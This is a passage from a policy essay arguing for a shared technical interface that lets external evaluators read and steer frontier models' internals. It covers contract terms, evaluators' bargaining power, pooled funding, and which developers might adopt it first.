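A common interface could also save developers work. Four organizations are coming to OpenAI with their own methods. If each needed a separate connection to the model, OpenAI's engineers would do similar work four times. One small interface could serve all four and any organizations that came later.

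### What would have to change

An agreement would first have to name the operations it allows, because "deep access" can mean anything from reading a safety document to changing activations. A usable clause might let an evaluator read the residual stream at any layer of three named checkpoints, add vectors to it, and publish the resulting scores after a security review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason to cover checkpoints. It argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development.

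Someone with bargaining power would also have to ask for the interface. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, who can accept the terms or lose the work. Government buyers and insurers have more leverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends building audits into public procurement and requiring explicit insurance for AI risks in government contracts. If an insurer charged less after an audit that included internals, developers would get a financial return from the interface that free safety research does not provide.

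Payment is also a problem, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please it. AVERI took no compensation for its audit work with Google DeepMind, and its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding for audits on a larger scale, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The same pool could pay for a common interface, so no single company would have to pay for software its competitors also use.

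OpenAI could be the first to adopt such an interface, on its own premises. It already runs probes, has several assessors to serve, and plans a follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. Letting assessors read the residual stream and add a vector to it on the on-site machines would be a modest step. However, OpenAI has recently been restricting the general public's access. It has withdrawn log-probabilities from its best models and is closing its fine-tuning service.

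Anthropic is the better candidate for a remote service because it has already let outsiders steer Claude and uses steering in its own safety tests. Google could take a third route by adding activation reading to the kind of enclave it has tested with AVERI. Any of the three developers could limit the risk by starting with an older model.
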